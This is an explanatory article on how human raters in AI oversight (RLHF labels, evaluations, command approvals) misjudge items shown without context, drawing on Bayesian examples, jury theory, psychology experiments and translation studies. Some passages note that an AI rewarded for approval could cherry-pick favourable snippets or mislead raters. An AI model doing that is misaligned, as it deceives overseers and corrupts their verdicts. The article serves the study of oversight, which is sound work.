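# Context loss when humans are asked oversight questions in isolation

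## What is an oversight question, and what is missing when it is asked in isolation?

An oversight question is a question put to a person in order to train, check or permit what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does. Examples are "Is this sentence accurate?", "Which of these two answers is better?" and "May the program delete this file?" The person who answers is called a rater, and the answer, which may be a label, a score, a preference or an approval, is called a verdict. Raters often see little more than the item they have to judge, but the right answer may also depend on the item's context: what the user wanted, what the source documents contain, how the AI reached its conclusion and what it assumed. An isolated question is an oversight question that the rater receives without some of the context its correct answer depends on.

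### How developers use verdicts

The best-known use is training. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the dominant method and divides it into four steps. First, raters rank several outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, where several raters judged the same output, the developers combine the rankings by majority rule or another method. Third, they use the results to build a reward model, a second AI model that can score any output. Fourth, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, so that it becomes more likely to produce high-scoring outputs. Some newer methods skip the reward model but still learn from the same kind of human preference.

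The link between verdict and score is a short formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a version of it to train simulated robots and game-playing programs, and Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability

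P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula has no term for why the rater chose A or what the rater had not seen, so an uninformed choice counts as much as an informed one.

Developers also use verdicts to evaluate finished systems. The main measure of InstructGPT's quality was again raters' preferences, this time on requests from customers whose data was not used in training.

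A third use is to get permission. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, carries out tasks by running commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, in its original default setting, the agent asks the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would take over most of these decisions in new sessions on several plans, and that manual approval would return if the check kept blocking the agent. A mistaken approval takes effect at once, whereas a mistaken training label is one among many thousands and does most of its damage when many raters make the same mistake, which is likely if they all lack the same context.

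### Why the questions are narrow

Oversight questions were kept short from the start to save human time. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to watch. They showed raters pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Raters took three to five seconds to answer on average, and a whole experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, and in the Atari games they were often easier to compare because they gave more context. The researchers chose roughly the shortest clip that did not leave raters spending most of their time working out what was going on.

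Text takes longer to judge than video clips. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports times for 21 raters who each judged 100 items in each of two datasets. A bare verdict took a little under a minute on average, and having raters talk through their reasons afterwards took about five times as long. That is the time raters need to explain their reasoning, which may differ from the time they need to take in added context. Asking for more than a verdict can also add little time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing between two long answers took 419 seconds, and choosing while also marking the good and bad passages took 455, only 9% more, probably because the raters had to read both answers closely anyway. A more detailed question adds little time if raters have already done the reading, but if the context is a forty-page trial report, reading it takes most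 of the time.

Developers also want raters to agree, and Coyne lists agreement between raters among the usual checks on whether verdicts are valid. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared two clips much more consistently than they scored one. The InstructGPT team at first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because raters lacked context and had to speculate too much about how someone would use the output. Toxic text, for example, does harm in a chatbot but may be useful to a researcher building a toxicity filter. The team replaced the question with narrower ones that required less context, such as whether the output contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

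Agreement is a weak guide to whether a question has enough context. The InstructGPT raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% of those they had discussed with each other (Stiennon et al., 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*). Discussion may have brought out things that one of them had overlooked, or it may just have made them conform. Raters can also agree on the wrong verdict because they all lack the same piece of context, such as a table.

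### An example: "the drug halved deaths"

Suppose a user asks an AI to summarize a clinical trial report, and the summary includes the sentence "the drug halved deaths." A rater sees only that sentence and must judge whether it is accurate. The rater may be missing four things.

One missing piece is the task, meaning what the user asked for. The sentence may be a good answer if the user wanted to know what the trial found in hospital patients, but if they wanted to know whether the drug would help an elderly relative at home, it could mislead them even if it is true of the trial. Raters often have to guess at the task even when they can see the user's words. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their raters had not written the requests and might misread what the user intended. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) give the example "Is coffee good for you?",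 where a positive answer about antioxidants is acceptable for most people but not for someone with certain health conditions. They used an AI model to sort 3,580 requests from five collections that researchers use to compare language models, and it classed about 18% as lacking information essential to any answer.

The rater may also lack the evidence, which in this example is the table in the trial report. Suppose the table lists 20 deaths among 500 patients on the drug and 40 among 500 on a placebo. A rater who has the table can check the sentence with simple arithmetic, but one who doesn't can only judge whether it sounds like something a trial might find.

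The AI's reasoning, meaning how it arrived at the sentence, is also missing. The AI may have divided 20 by 40, taken the phrase from a press release, or read the wrong row of the table, one that counted deaths and transfers to intensive care together. Faulty reasoning can still produce a true sentence by luck, so knowing the reasoning does not always change the verdict on that sentence. But it does change how far the rater should trust the rest of the summary.

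Assumptions are the last thing that can be missing. The table may count only deaths in hospital, and the AI may have written "deaths" as if that made no difference. Suppose that another 25 patients on the drug and 10 on the placebo died after they went home. The totals are then 45 and 50, so the drug cut deaths by only a tenth. The table supports the sentence only with a missing premise, an unstated claim without which the stated reasons do not support the conclusion. Here the premise is that few patients died after discharge, or that the drug halved those deaths as well. A rater who had the table but not the definition of its columns would wrongly confirm the sentence with some confidence.

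Mistakes of this kind are common in AI summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original scientific texts. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 stated their conclusions broadly, for instance as a present-tense claim about patients in general. Between 65 and 80 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts did so, with the highest number when the instructions asked for accuracy. Summaries by the Claude models tested did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect. The study measured how the claims were worded, not whether the broader ones were false, and its newest models date from early 2025. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, tested somewhat newer models on trial records and found that the most common fault was making claims the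 record did not support, though this finding is based on one person's scoring of 51 outputs.

A question is isolated only if the context it omits would change the answer. This criterion comes from automated fact-checking, but it carries over well. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) test whether missing context matters by writing out a claim with as much context as possible, looking up evidence separately for the short and full versions, and comparing the results. One of their examples is a claim that "the court" helped Bush to the presidency when a divided ruling stopped the recount in Florida. The claim does not name the court, but only one court fits. "John Smith supports government regulations" has no obvious gap, but if Smith was talking about electric vehicles on a podcast and opposes regulation elsewhere, a checker may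 find the opposing remarks and mark a faithful claim false. The wording of a question is therefore a poor guide to whether it is isolated, and often the only way to find out is to get the context and check whether the answer changes.

### Irving and Askell's case against relying on direct questions

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, distinguish two ways of asking for a judgment. Direct questioning asks for a verdict with no argument or assistance: "Do you prefer A or B?" The alternative is to ask the same question "in light of argument S." In the drug example, S might be "the table counts only deaths in hospital," and a rater who reads it knows what to check. Irving and Askell suggested that direct questions may get less accurate answers than questions aimed at the reasoning behind a preference, a hypothesis they called for experiments to test. OpenAI's short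 summary of the paper, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), adds that people's judgments of how wrong an action is can vary with whether the word "morally" appears in the question.

They gave four reasons why direct answers can be wrong:

- **Bias.** Direct answers tend to reflect fast, intuitive judgment, with its prejudices, when the aim is to capture slower deliberation as well.
- **Lack of domain knowledge.** Whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice may depend on details of medicine and law that the rater does not know.
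- **Limited cognitive capacity.** Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, need more working out than a person can do, especially in a short time.
- **Local correctness.** The right answer may depend on the community. In a trust game an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back, and in one community the right amount may be at least half. Earlier players could supply that answer if asked what a trustee should return, but not if asked what most trustees do return.

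Calling an answer wrong requires a standard, and Irving and Askell took theirs, reflective equilibrium, from philosophy. Under this standard, the right answer is the one a person would give after seeing their own biases, with access to all the world's knowledge and as much time to think as they liked. Irving and Askell doubted that reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people. The standard is easier to apply to the drug sentence because there is a table to check it against.

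None of the four reasons is called missing context. Lack of domain knowledge comes close, since a good explanation can supply part of what the rater needs. Local correctness can also involve missing context, when the rater doesn't know which community the question is about. Bias and limited capacity are different problems, and an argument S can even make them worse. Irving and Askell warned that a judge who likes to have their opinions confirmed may welcome a misleading argument.

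### What showing more can repair

Giving the full table, with its columns defined, to a rater who got the drug sentence wrong shows whether the error came from missing context, lack of skill or bias. If the rater now judges the sentence correctly, the missing context caused the error. If the rater cannot work out a death rate, the cause is lack of skill. If the rater distrusts all drug companies and rejects the sentence whatever the table contains, the cause is bias.

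Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, draw a similar distinction. They class the rater's partial view as a tractable problem, meaning that better practice within RLHF could address it. They class two other problems as fundamental: people judge difficult work badly even with perfect information and plenty of time, and an AI can mislead them. They cite an experiment in which raters missed more than half of the critical errors in AI summaries despite having unlimited time. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp, since a rater who has the whole report but only a minute to read it is in much the same position as one who never received it. They also class the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback as fundamental, which limits how tractable the partial view is, because someone has to pay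 for raters to read the extra material.

Other recent work looks at errors that more context may not fix. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who checked an AI's work knowing that it was usually right, and warn that raters' biases can lead to systematic errors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many raters have no real opinion on what they are judging and make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Some of that inconsistency could come from questions that give too little context, since Ghafouri and colleagues also note that people read identical questions differently, and a fuller question leaves less to interpretation. Malaviya and colleagues found weak support for this. When they told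 human raters more about the user and left the AI's answers unchanged, agreement rose by three to five percentage points, although none of the increases was statistically significant.

According to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), past theoretical analyses of RLHF assumed that raters see everything that happens. Research on scalable oversight assumes instead that the AI knows more than the rater. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes scalable oversight as rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it. Three of its methods can restore context. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a human judge, and each has a reason to bring up what the other left out. In decomposition, people or AIs split a hard question into smaller ones, each with little enough context for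 a rater to take in, and then combine the answers. In interactive judging, the judge can question the AI or ask for material, such as the trial's table, before giving a verdict.

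## How does missing context change a verdict, and do raters notice?

A rater can reason correctly from the evidence shown and still reach the wrong verdict, because the omitted evidence may outweigh it. Probability theory shows how large that error can be, but experiments are needed to find out whether people notice that something is missing and allow for it.

### Omission in numbers

Take the sentence "the drug halved deaths" again, and suppose that the rater starts with no idea whether it is true, so that the odds are even, or 1 to 1. The developer then shows the rater a snippet, a single line of the trial report, which notes that mortality was much lower in the group on the drug. A report might contain such a line even if the claim is false, since a drug that cut deaths by a quarter could earn the same wording. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the line is three times as likely to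 appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

Here the fraction is 3, so the odds become 3 to 1 and the probability that the claim is true is 75%. A rater would therefore be right to mark the sentence "probably accurate."

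Now suppose the developer left out a passage of the report that lists many deaths among patients on the drug after they went home. This passage is 30 times as likely to appear if the claim is false as if it is true. (The 30 is also illustrative, and it already allows for what the rater learned from the snippet, so that a fact reported in both passages counts only once.) The snippet is still true and still triples the odds, but the omitted passage divides them by 30. The odds become 3 × 1/30, or 1 to 10, and the probability falls to about 9%.

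Weaker missing evidence would not have changed the verdict. If the passage were only twice as likely under a false claim as under a true one, the odds would be 3 to 2, or 60%, and the rater would still say "probably accurate", but with less confidence. The effect depends on the strength of the missing evidence relative to the evidence shown and has little to do with length, so a footnote that defines one column of a table can outweigh forty pages of report.

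### When someone chose the snippet

The 75% also assumes that whoever picked the snippet did so without regard to which side it favoured. Suppose instead that a party who wants the sentence approved, such as a drug company's press office or the AI itself if its training rewards approval, searched the report for a favourable line. The rater then learns only that the search found one. If the search would succeed with probability 0.95 when the claim is true and 0.8 when it is false, the fraction in Bayes' rule is 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19, and the probability that the claim is true is about 54%, only slightly above the 50% the rater started with.

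A success rate of 0.8 for a false claim may look high, but long documents make searching easy. Suppose that each line of the report has a 30% chance of sounding favourable if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false, independently of the other lines. A single line taken at random then gives the 75% from before. The value of a favourable line drops quickly as the searcher gets more lines to choose from:

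| Lines to choose from | Chance of finding a favourable line if the claim is true | Same chance if the claim is false | Probability of the claim after seeing the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| 5 | 83% | 41% | 67% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 88% | 53% |

The lines of a real report are not independent, so the drop is slower than these figures show, but any extra material still gives the searcher more chances.

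A rater would learn more from a failed search than from a successful one. With the earlier figures, the searcher finds nothing 5% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, so a failed search lowers the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 20%. Raters seldom learn of a failed search, because nobody sends them anything when a search finds nothing.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, makes the same point with a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker chose those three flips before looking, the probability that the coin favours heads is 89%. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6%.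 The same true statement supports opposite conclusions, so a listener has to consider both the fact and how the speaker chose it. Yudkowsky also warns against using this as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome evidence. A selected snippet is still some evidence, as the 54% shows, and the warning about selection applies most to people who are hearing about a subject for the first time and from one side only, as many raters are with each new item. Ought, a research group that had people judge arguments in small pieces, found cases where genuine quotations misled judges who could not see the source text.

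### Why more raters do not help

The Condorcet jury theorem is the mathematical case for taking a majority verdict among several raters. If each juror is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, showed that this result fails when all the jurors rely on the same evidence. In their model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. As the jury grows, its verdict approaches the best possible reading of that evidence, which is wrong if the evidence is misleading. The chance of a correct majority therefore approaches, but never exceeds, the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

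Suppose that one snippet in five points to the wrong verdict, and that each rater reads a snippet correctly 70% of the time. A single rater is then right about 62% of the time, including the times when misreading a misleading snippet gives the right answer. A majority of 11 raters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of a thousand would be right 80% of the time. The first ten extra raters help because individual misreadings cancel out. Adding more helps little, because most raters will agree on the wrong label for the items with misleading snippets, so a developer who required 95% confidence in each label could not get it by hiring more people.

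The theorem holds again if the jurors have different evidence. Dietrich and List describe a case in which each juror has a separate item of evidence about the crime, and the jury approaches certainty as it grows. So five raters who each see a different part of the trial report are more likely to expose a misleading line than five who see the same part. In a simple majority vote, though, the others could still outvote the one rater who saw the passage on later deaths.

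### Premises that raters supply themselves

Raters fill in an argument's missing premise, usually without noticing, and they don't all fill it in the same way. The Monty Hall problem, which Yudkowsky's essay also discusses, is an example. A game show contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a prize. The host opens door 2, which is empty, and offers a switch to door 3. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, the contestant should switch. If the host always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally good. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, the contestant should stay. People can argue about this puzzle for a long time when each assumes a different rule for the host and answers correctly under that rule.

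The same thing can happen with the table of deaths in the drug trial. One rater assumes that the table covers the whole trial and marks the sentence accurate. Another suspects that the table stops at discharge and marks the sentence inaccurate. Neither has reasoned badly. The developer sees a disagreement about accuracy, but the raters disagree about what a column means. A majority vote only records which assumption is more common. Dietrich and List mention a similar case, in which one juror takes a defendant's smile as a sign of innocence and another takes it as a sign of guilt.

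One remedy is to write the premise into the question, as in "If the table counts every death up to the end of the trial, is this sentence accurate?" Malaviya and colleagues did something similar by attaching follow-up questions and answers to vague requests, which told raters more about the user. The model lacks this context too, so it has to assume something about the user when it answers a vague request. If the rater assumes something else, a low score reflects the mismatch as much as the quality of the answer.

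### Questions that take something for granted

The question itself can also mislead by assuming something that may be false. "How well does the summary explain why the drug halved deaths?" assumes that the drug did halve them. A rater who answers four out of five appears to accept that claim, while a score of one could mean either that the explanation is poor or that there was nothing to explain. "Has the AI corrected its mistake about the death rate?" has the same flaw, since "no" is the right answer both when the mistake is still there and when the AI never made one.

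A presupposition can be ambiguous as well as false. "Is the death rate in the summary correct?" presupposes that the trial has one death rate for patients on the drug. The trial in the example has two, 4% in hospital and 9% including later deaths. If the summary says 4%, a rater who checks the hospital table will say yes, and one who checks the full follow-up will say no.

Extra evidence does not fully repair a question that rests on a mistake. A rater who reads the whole report will discover that the drug did not halve deaths, but cannot record this on a scale from one to five. They need an option such as "the question rests on a mistake", or a separate question about the disputed fact. Comparisons have a milder version of the problem, because "Which summary is more accurate?" presupposes that the summaries differ in accuracy. If they don't, raters who are forced to choose can only guess.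 Over many raters, unbiased guesses cancel out, but if most raters break ties in favour of the longer summary, the data will make their preference for length look like a preference for accuracy.

### A missing standard of comparison

Suppose a rater has to score how well a drug worked and is told only that 20 of the 500 patients who took it died. Without the figure for the placebo group, the rater cannot tell whether a 4% death rate is good. People who have nothing to compare a number with tend to rely on whatever else they can judge, and this can reverse their preferences.

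Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. Among students who saw only one, those shown the clean copy tended to offer more. Without a comparison, students could tell that a torn cover was bad but not whether 10,000 entries was a lot.

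In a second study, 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago set salaries for two programmers. One had written 70 programs in a language named KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, a later review by Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), gives the salary figures. Students who saw both candidates offered $33,200 to the experienced one and $31,200 to the one with high grades. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 to the experienced one or $32,700 to the one with high grades. Most of the reversal came from the experienced candidate, whose offer was $6,400 lower when seen alone. The students also rated how clear an idea they had of what each figure meant, on a scale from one to four, and averaged 3.7 for grades but only 2.1 for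 the number of programs. In both studies, the preference in one of the two conditions was statistically weak on its own, but the change between seeing one option and seeing both was clear.

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a reference point, so they have little influence when people see an item alone and more when a second item provides a comparison. Knowing the typical range of values can also provide one. Hsee and colleagues give the example of two business school applicants with test scores of 610 and 590. Assessors who know nothing about the test, and see only one applicant each, will rate the two about the same. If they know that the average is 600, they will judge one score good and the other bad, and if they know that it is 500, they will judge both good. For the drug trial, the missing reference point is the share of placebo patients who died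 in hospital, 8%, which a rater can read in a second.

Judging items alone can make people prefer less to more. Hsee (1998) found that people valued a set of 24 intact dishes above a set with the same 24, seven more intact ones and a few broken pieces, but only when they saw one set at a time. *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations* (Vonasch, Hung and colleagues, 2023) reported a mostly successful replication. According to a conference talk about the replication, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), the "less is better" effect appeared in all three studies that the team repeated, with 403 participants. The effect was larger than the original in one study and less than half the original size in another. The evidence that people prefer more when they see both options was weaker.

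In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored AI responses from one to seven, either one at a time or in pairs. The rankings derived from the two sets of scores were inconsistent for 58% of 500 comparisons. Some of that must be noise, since nobody repeats seven-point scores exactly, but the researchers attribute the mismatch to annotators attending to different qualities in the two settings. Christiano and colleagues found that people are more consistent when they compare two clips than when they score one, but this result suggests that comparison may also change what people are judging.

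Comparison isn't always the better guide, either. Hsee and Zhang argued in 2004 that people usually predict how much they will like something while comparing it with alternatives, but then experience it by itself. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated and extended two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. A chatbot user normally gets one answer, so the user may never notice a difference that decides a side-by-side comparison. The argument is weaker for a question of fact, such as whether the drug worked, because the right answer depends partly on the placebo figure.

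### Do people allow for what they cannot see?

A rater who knew that context was missing could make up for some of the loss by being less confident or asking for more context. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether people do this when the gap is obvious. They gave 137 students six short legal cases: two civil, two criminal and two about child custody. Every student read a paragraph of background. Some students, the "jury", also read both sides' arguments and voted for one side. The others read one side's arguments or none, and predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. The jurors made the same prediction about other jurors. Students read repeatedly in the instructions that the jurors had seen both sides. The arguments added no facts to the background and were easy to anticipate, so a student who had read only one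 side could have worked out roughly what the other would argue.

Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff. The average was 9.5 among those who read only the defendant's arguments and 11.3 among those who read both. One-sided readers leaned towards the side they had read, even though they knew the voters had read both. The gap was largest when the two sides' arguments were equally persuasive, which is also when the missing side matters most.

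The students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. One-sided readers gave narrower ranges than the jurors, averaging 10.4 votes against 11.1, although they should have given wider ones because they had an additional thing to be unsure about. The difference is small but statistically reliable. Brenner and colleagues explain it by saying that one side's case is coherent, and people feel surer of a consistent story than of two that conflict. One-sided readers also grew more confident as they worked through the cases, while jurors grew less confident. This is a worrying sign for raters who judge hundreds of items in a row.

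One-sided evidence reliably biased predictions but did not always make them less accurate. Readers of the plaintiff's side missed the true share of votes by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for both the jurors and the readers of the defendant's side. Luck probably explains why the defendant's readers did as well as the jurors. Actual votes for the plaintiff averaged a little under 10 out of 20, fewer than the jurors had predicted, so a bias towards the defendant moved predictions closer to the actual result.

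A third experiment showed 203 students filmed closing speeches of nearly four minutes a side. The gap between the plaintiff-only and defendant-only groups grew from about three votes to about five (12.6 against 7.7), and the one-sided groups again gave narrower ranges. Evidently, hearing longer and livelier arguments from one side did not make viewers think of the other side.

In the fourth experiment, half of the students had to say, before making their prediction, whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This cut the gap from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average the students expected the missing side to be only slightly weaker, so they had failed to think about it rather than dismissed it. When asked, 60% of them also said they would be more confident if they had seen both sides, the opposite of how the students in the earlier experiments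 had behaved.

### When nobody mentions the gap

Unlike Brenner's subjects, raters often don't know that they have only half the information. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) studied that situation in *The illusion of information adequacy*, with 1,261 people recruited online. Participants read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommended either merging it with another school or keeping it separate. A control group of 252 read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Two groups of about 500 each read the neutral point and the three arguments for only one side.

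The half-informed readers thought their information was as adequate as the fully informed readers did, and felt just as competent to decide. The researchers tested for equivalence as well as for a difference, so this is stronger evidence than a failure to find a gap. But the groups' recommendations differed widely. Merging was favoured by 55% of the fully informed readers, about 88% of those who had read only the case for it, and about 23% of those who had read only the case against. Half-informed readers were also more confident than fully informed readers, at 71 out of 100 against 65, and each group expected most other people to agree with its choice.

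Half of the people in each one-sided group then read a second article with the arguments they had missed. Gehlbach and colleagues had expected them to keep their first opinion, and most did (64% in one group and 68% in the other). But about a third changed their minds, which was enough to make the groups' recommendations indistinguishable from the control group's. Confidence also fell from 71 to 67. This suggests that supplying context late can repair verdicts, though the school was fictional and few participants are likely to have had strong views about it. Gehlbach and colleagues accept the objection that their readers could not have known about the missing arguments, but reply that real life is often like that. Raters, too, often have no way to know what was left out.

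### Do payment, feedback or a little knowledge help?

Students and online volunteers may not have tried hard enough. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, paid people for accuracy and let them start only after they had answered test questions about how the computer would select the evidence. Subjects estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding others only if there were fewer than three of those. In one round, subjects whose guess matched the first number saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130, but not the other two numbers, 50 and 90. Subjects who remembered the rule could infer that both hidden numbers were below 100, and so probably around 70, and correctly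 estimate the average as 110. A control group that saw "70" in place of each hidden number answered 110 on average, while subjects who had to make the inference answered 119.

Across eight rounds, hiding some of the numbers moved estimates about halfway from the correct answer to the plain average of the visible numbers. The halfway figure combines many subjects who answered correctly with many who ignored the hidden numbers completely. Feedback on six earlier rounds did not reduce the neglect, and more complicated numbers increased it. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, also found strong neglect of selection in an investment game where people learned from others' results.

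A short briefing may make a rater more overconfident, and less likely to ask for the full report, than no briefing at all. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, had 86 students diagnose patients from lists of symptoms. Some students had no medical information, some studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and some kept the sheet throughout. Those who studied it for five minutes overestimated their accuracy the most. They were also the least likely to ask for more symptoms, doing so in 42% of their decisions after the first set, compared with 60% in each of the other two groups. The sample is small and comes almost entirely from one women's college, and the five-minute group's lower accuracy in the first experiment did not recur in the second.

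None of these subjects were trained raters, and none were judging AI output. Brenner's students predicted other people's votes instead of giving their own verdicts, and Enke's subjects estimated averages. Professional raters work from written guidelines, can sometimes skip an item they cannot judge, and may learn over months what Enke's subjects did not learn from a few rounds of feedback. But they also work quickly and are seldom told when half of the evidence is missing. The experiments show that intelligent adults often fail to correct for missing evidence even when they know it is missing and have money at stake, but they do not measure how large the error would be for a rater checking an AI's summary.

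Both Brenner and Enke found that a reminder helps. Enke's on-screen note to consider the numbers that did not appear cut neglect of them by about half. A developer could easily add a similar line to a rating form, such as "What might the rest of the report contain that would change your answer?" But Brenner's students could predict the opposing arguments from the background, and Enke's subjects could calculate the likely value of a hidden number. A rater who sees one line of the trial report can become suitably doubtful but cannot work out how many patients died after discharge.

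## How much do verdicts change when raters see a snippet instead of the whole text?

Studies of machine translation are closer to AI oversight than the experiments on one-sided evidence, because professionals have judged one system's translations both as single sentences and as whole articles. In studies of online moderation, people have also labeled comments as toxic or harmless with and without the surrounding conversation.

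### The claim that a machine had matched human translators

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that a Microsoft system translated Chinese news as well as professional translators did, meaning that ratings of the two showed no statistically significant difference. Bilingual crowd workers looked at one sentence at a time and scored its translation from 0 to 100.

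Rating single sentences was standard practice at WMT, an annual conference where research groups compare their translation systems on the same texts. A rater could judge several sentences in the time it took to read and judge one article. The method also suited the systems of that period, which translated each sentence separately, so their sentences were consistent with each other only by chance. But human translators read the whole article, and raters who saw single sentences could not give them credit for it.

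*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) tested whether this explained the result, using the same human and machine translations and eight professional raters. Four raters judged which translation better expressed the Chinese original (adequacy). The other four judged which was better English (fluency), without seeing the Chinese. Each rater compared the two translations of 50 articles, which in this collection average eight sentences, and of 104 single sentences in random order. Raters could declare a tie, and they did not know which translation was human.

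| Question | What raters saw | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Adequacy | Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency | Whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

When raters saw single sentences, the machine translation's lead in adequacy was small enough to be due to chance, which agrees with the original claim. When they saw whole articles, they preferred the human translation by a statistically significant margin. Raters judging fluency preferred the human translation in both cases, but with whole articles they chose the machine less often and declared more ties.

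The study was small. Half of the raters had judged sentences from articles they had also read, so the researchers discarded those raters' sentence verdicts, which left two people per question. A significant result in only one condition doesn't prove that the conditions differ, but the counts suggest that they do. Leaving out ties, the human translation won 46% of the adequacy comparisons on sentences and 58% of those on articles. If all the ratings were independent, chance would produce a gap that large a little over 1% of the time. But two raters judged each text, so the ratings were not fully independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

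Another possible explanation is that an article contains more sentences to compare, so a slight advantage in each adds up to a clear one overall. This may explain some of the fluency result, but it fits the adequacy result poorly, because adequacy raters who judged single sentences leaned, if anything, towards the machine.

### An error that no single sentence reveals

Läubli and colleagues looked for the cause in articles where raters were divided over the sentences but clearly preferred the human version of the whole. One, six sentences long, was about a new phone app. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A bilingual rater who saw only one of these sentences could reject "Twitter", but might well accept either of the other names. Someone reading the whole article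 in English would not know whether it was about one app or three.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), a larger follow-up, gives a second example. The machine translation of a news story from Hong Kong has "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in its first sentence and "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in its second. A fluency rater who sees only the second sentence has no reason to doubt the festival's name.

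### How much of the parity claim was due to missing context?

Besides the lack of context, the follow-up found two other weaknesses in the parity claim: the choice of raters and the test material. Two professional translators ranked the human translations clearly above the machine's, while the rankings of three language-technology researchers did not reliably separate them. Half of the test material was English text translated into Chinese. Such text tends to be simpler, and on that half the machine did at least as well as the human translator.

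The follow-up also repeated the comparison with a second human translation, which an agency had edited heavily for fluent English. This time context made little difference. In adequacy, the human version led the machine by 47% to 35% on single sentences and by 50% to 41% on articles. In fluency, it led by 58% to 21% on sentences and by 61% to 18% on articles. The effect of context therefore depends on which errors the competing texts contain and, with so few raters, may also depend on who the raters are.

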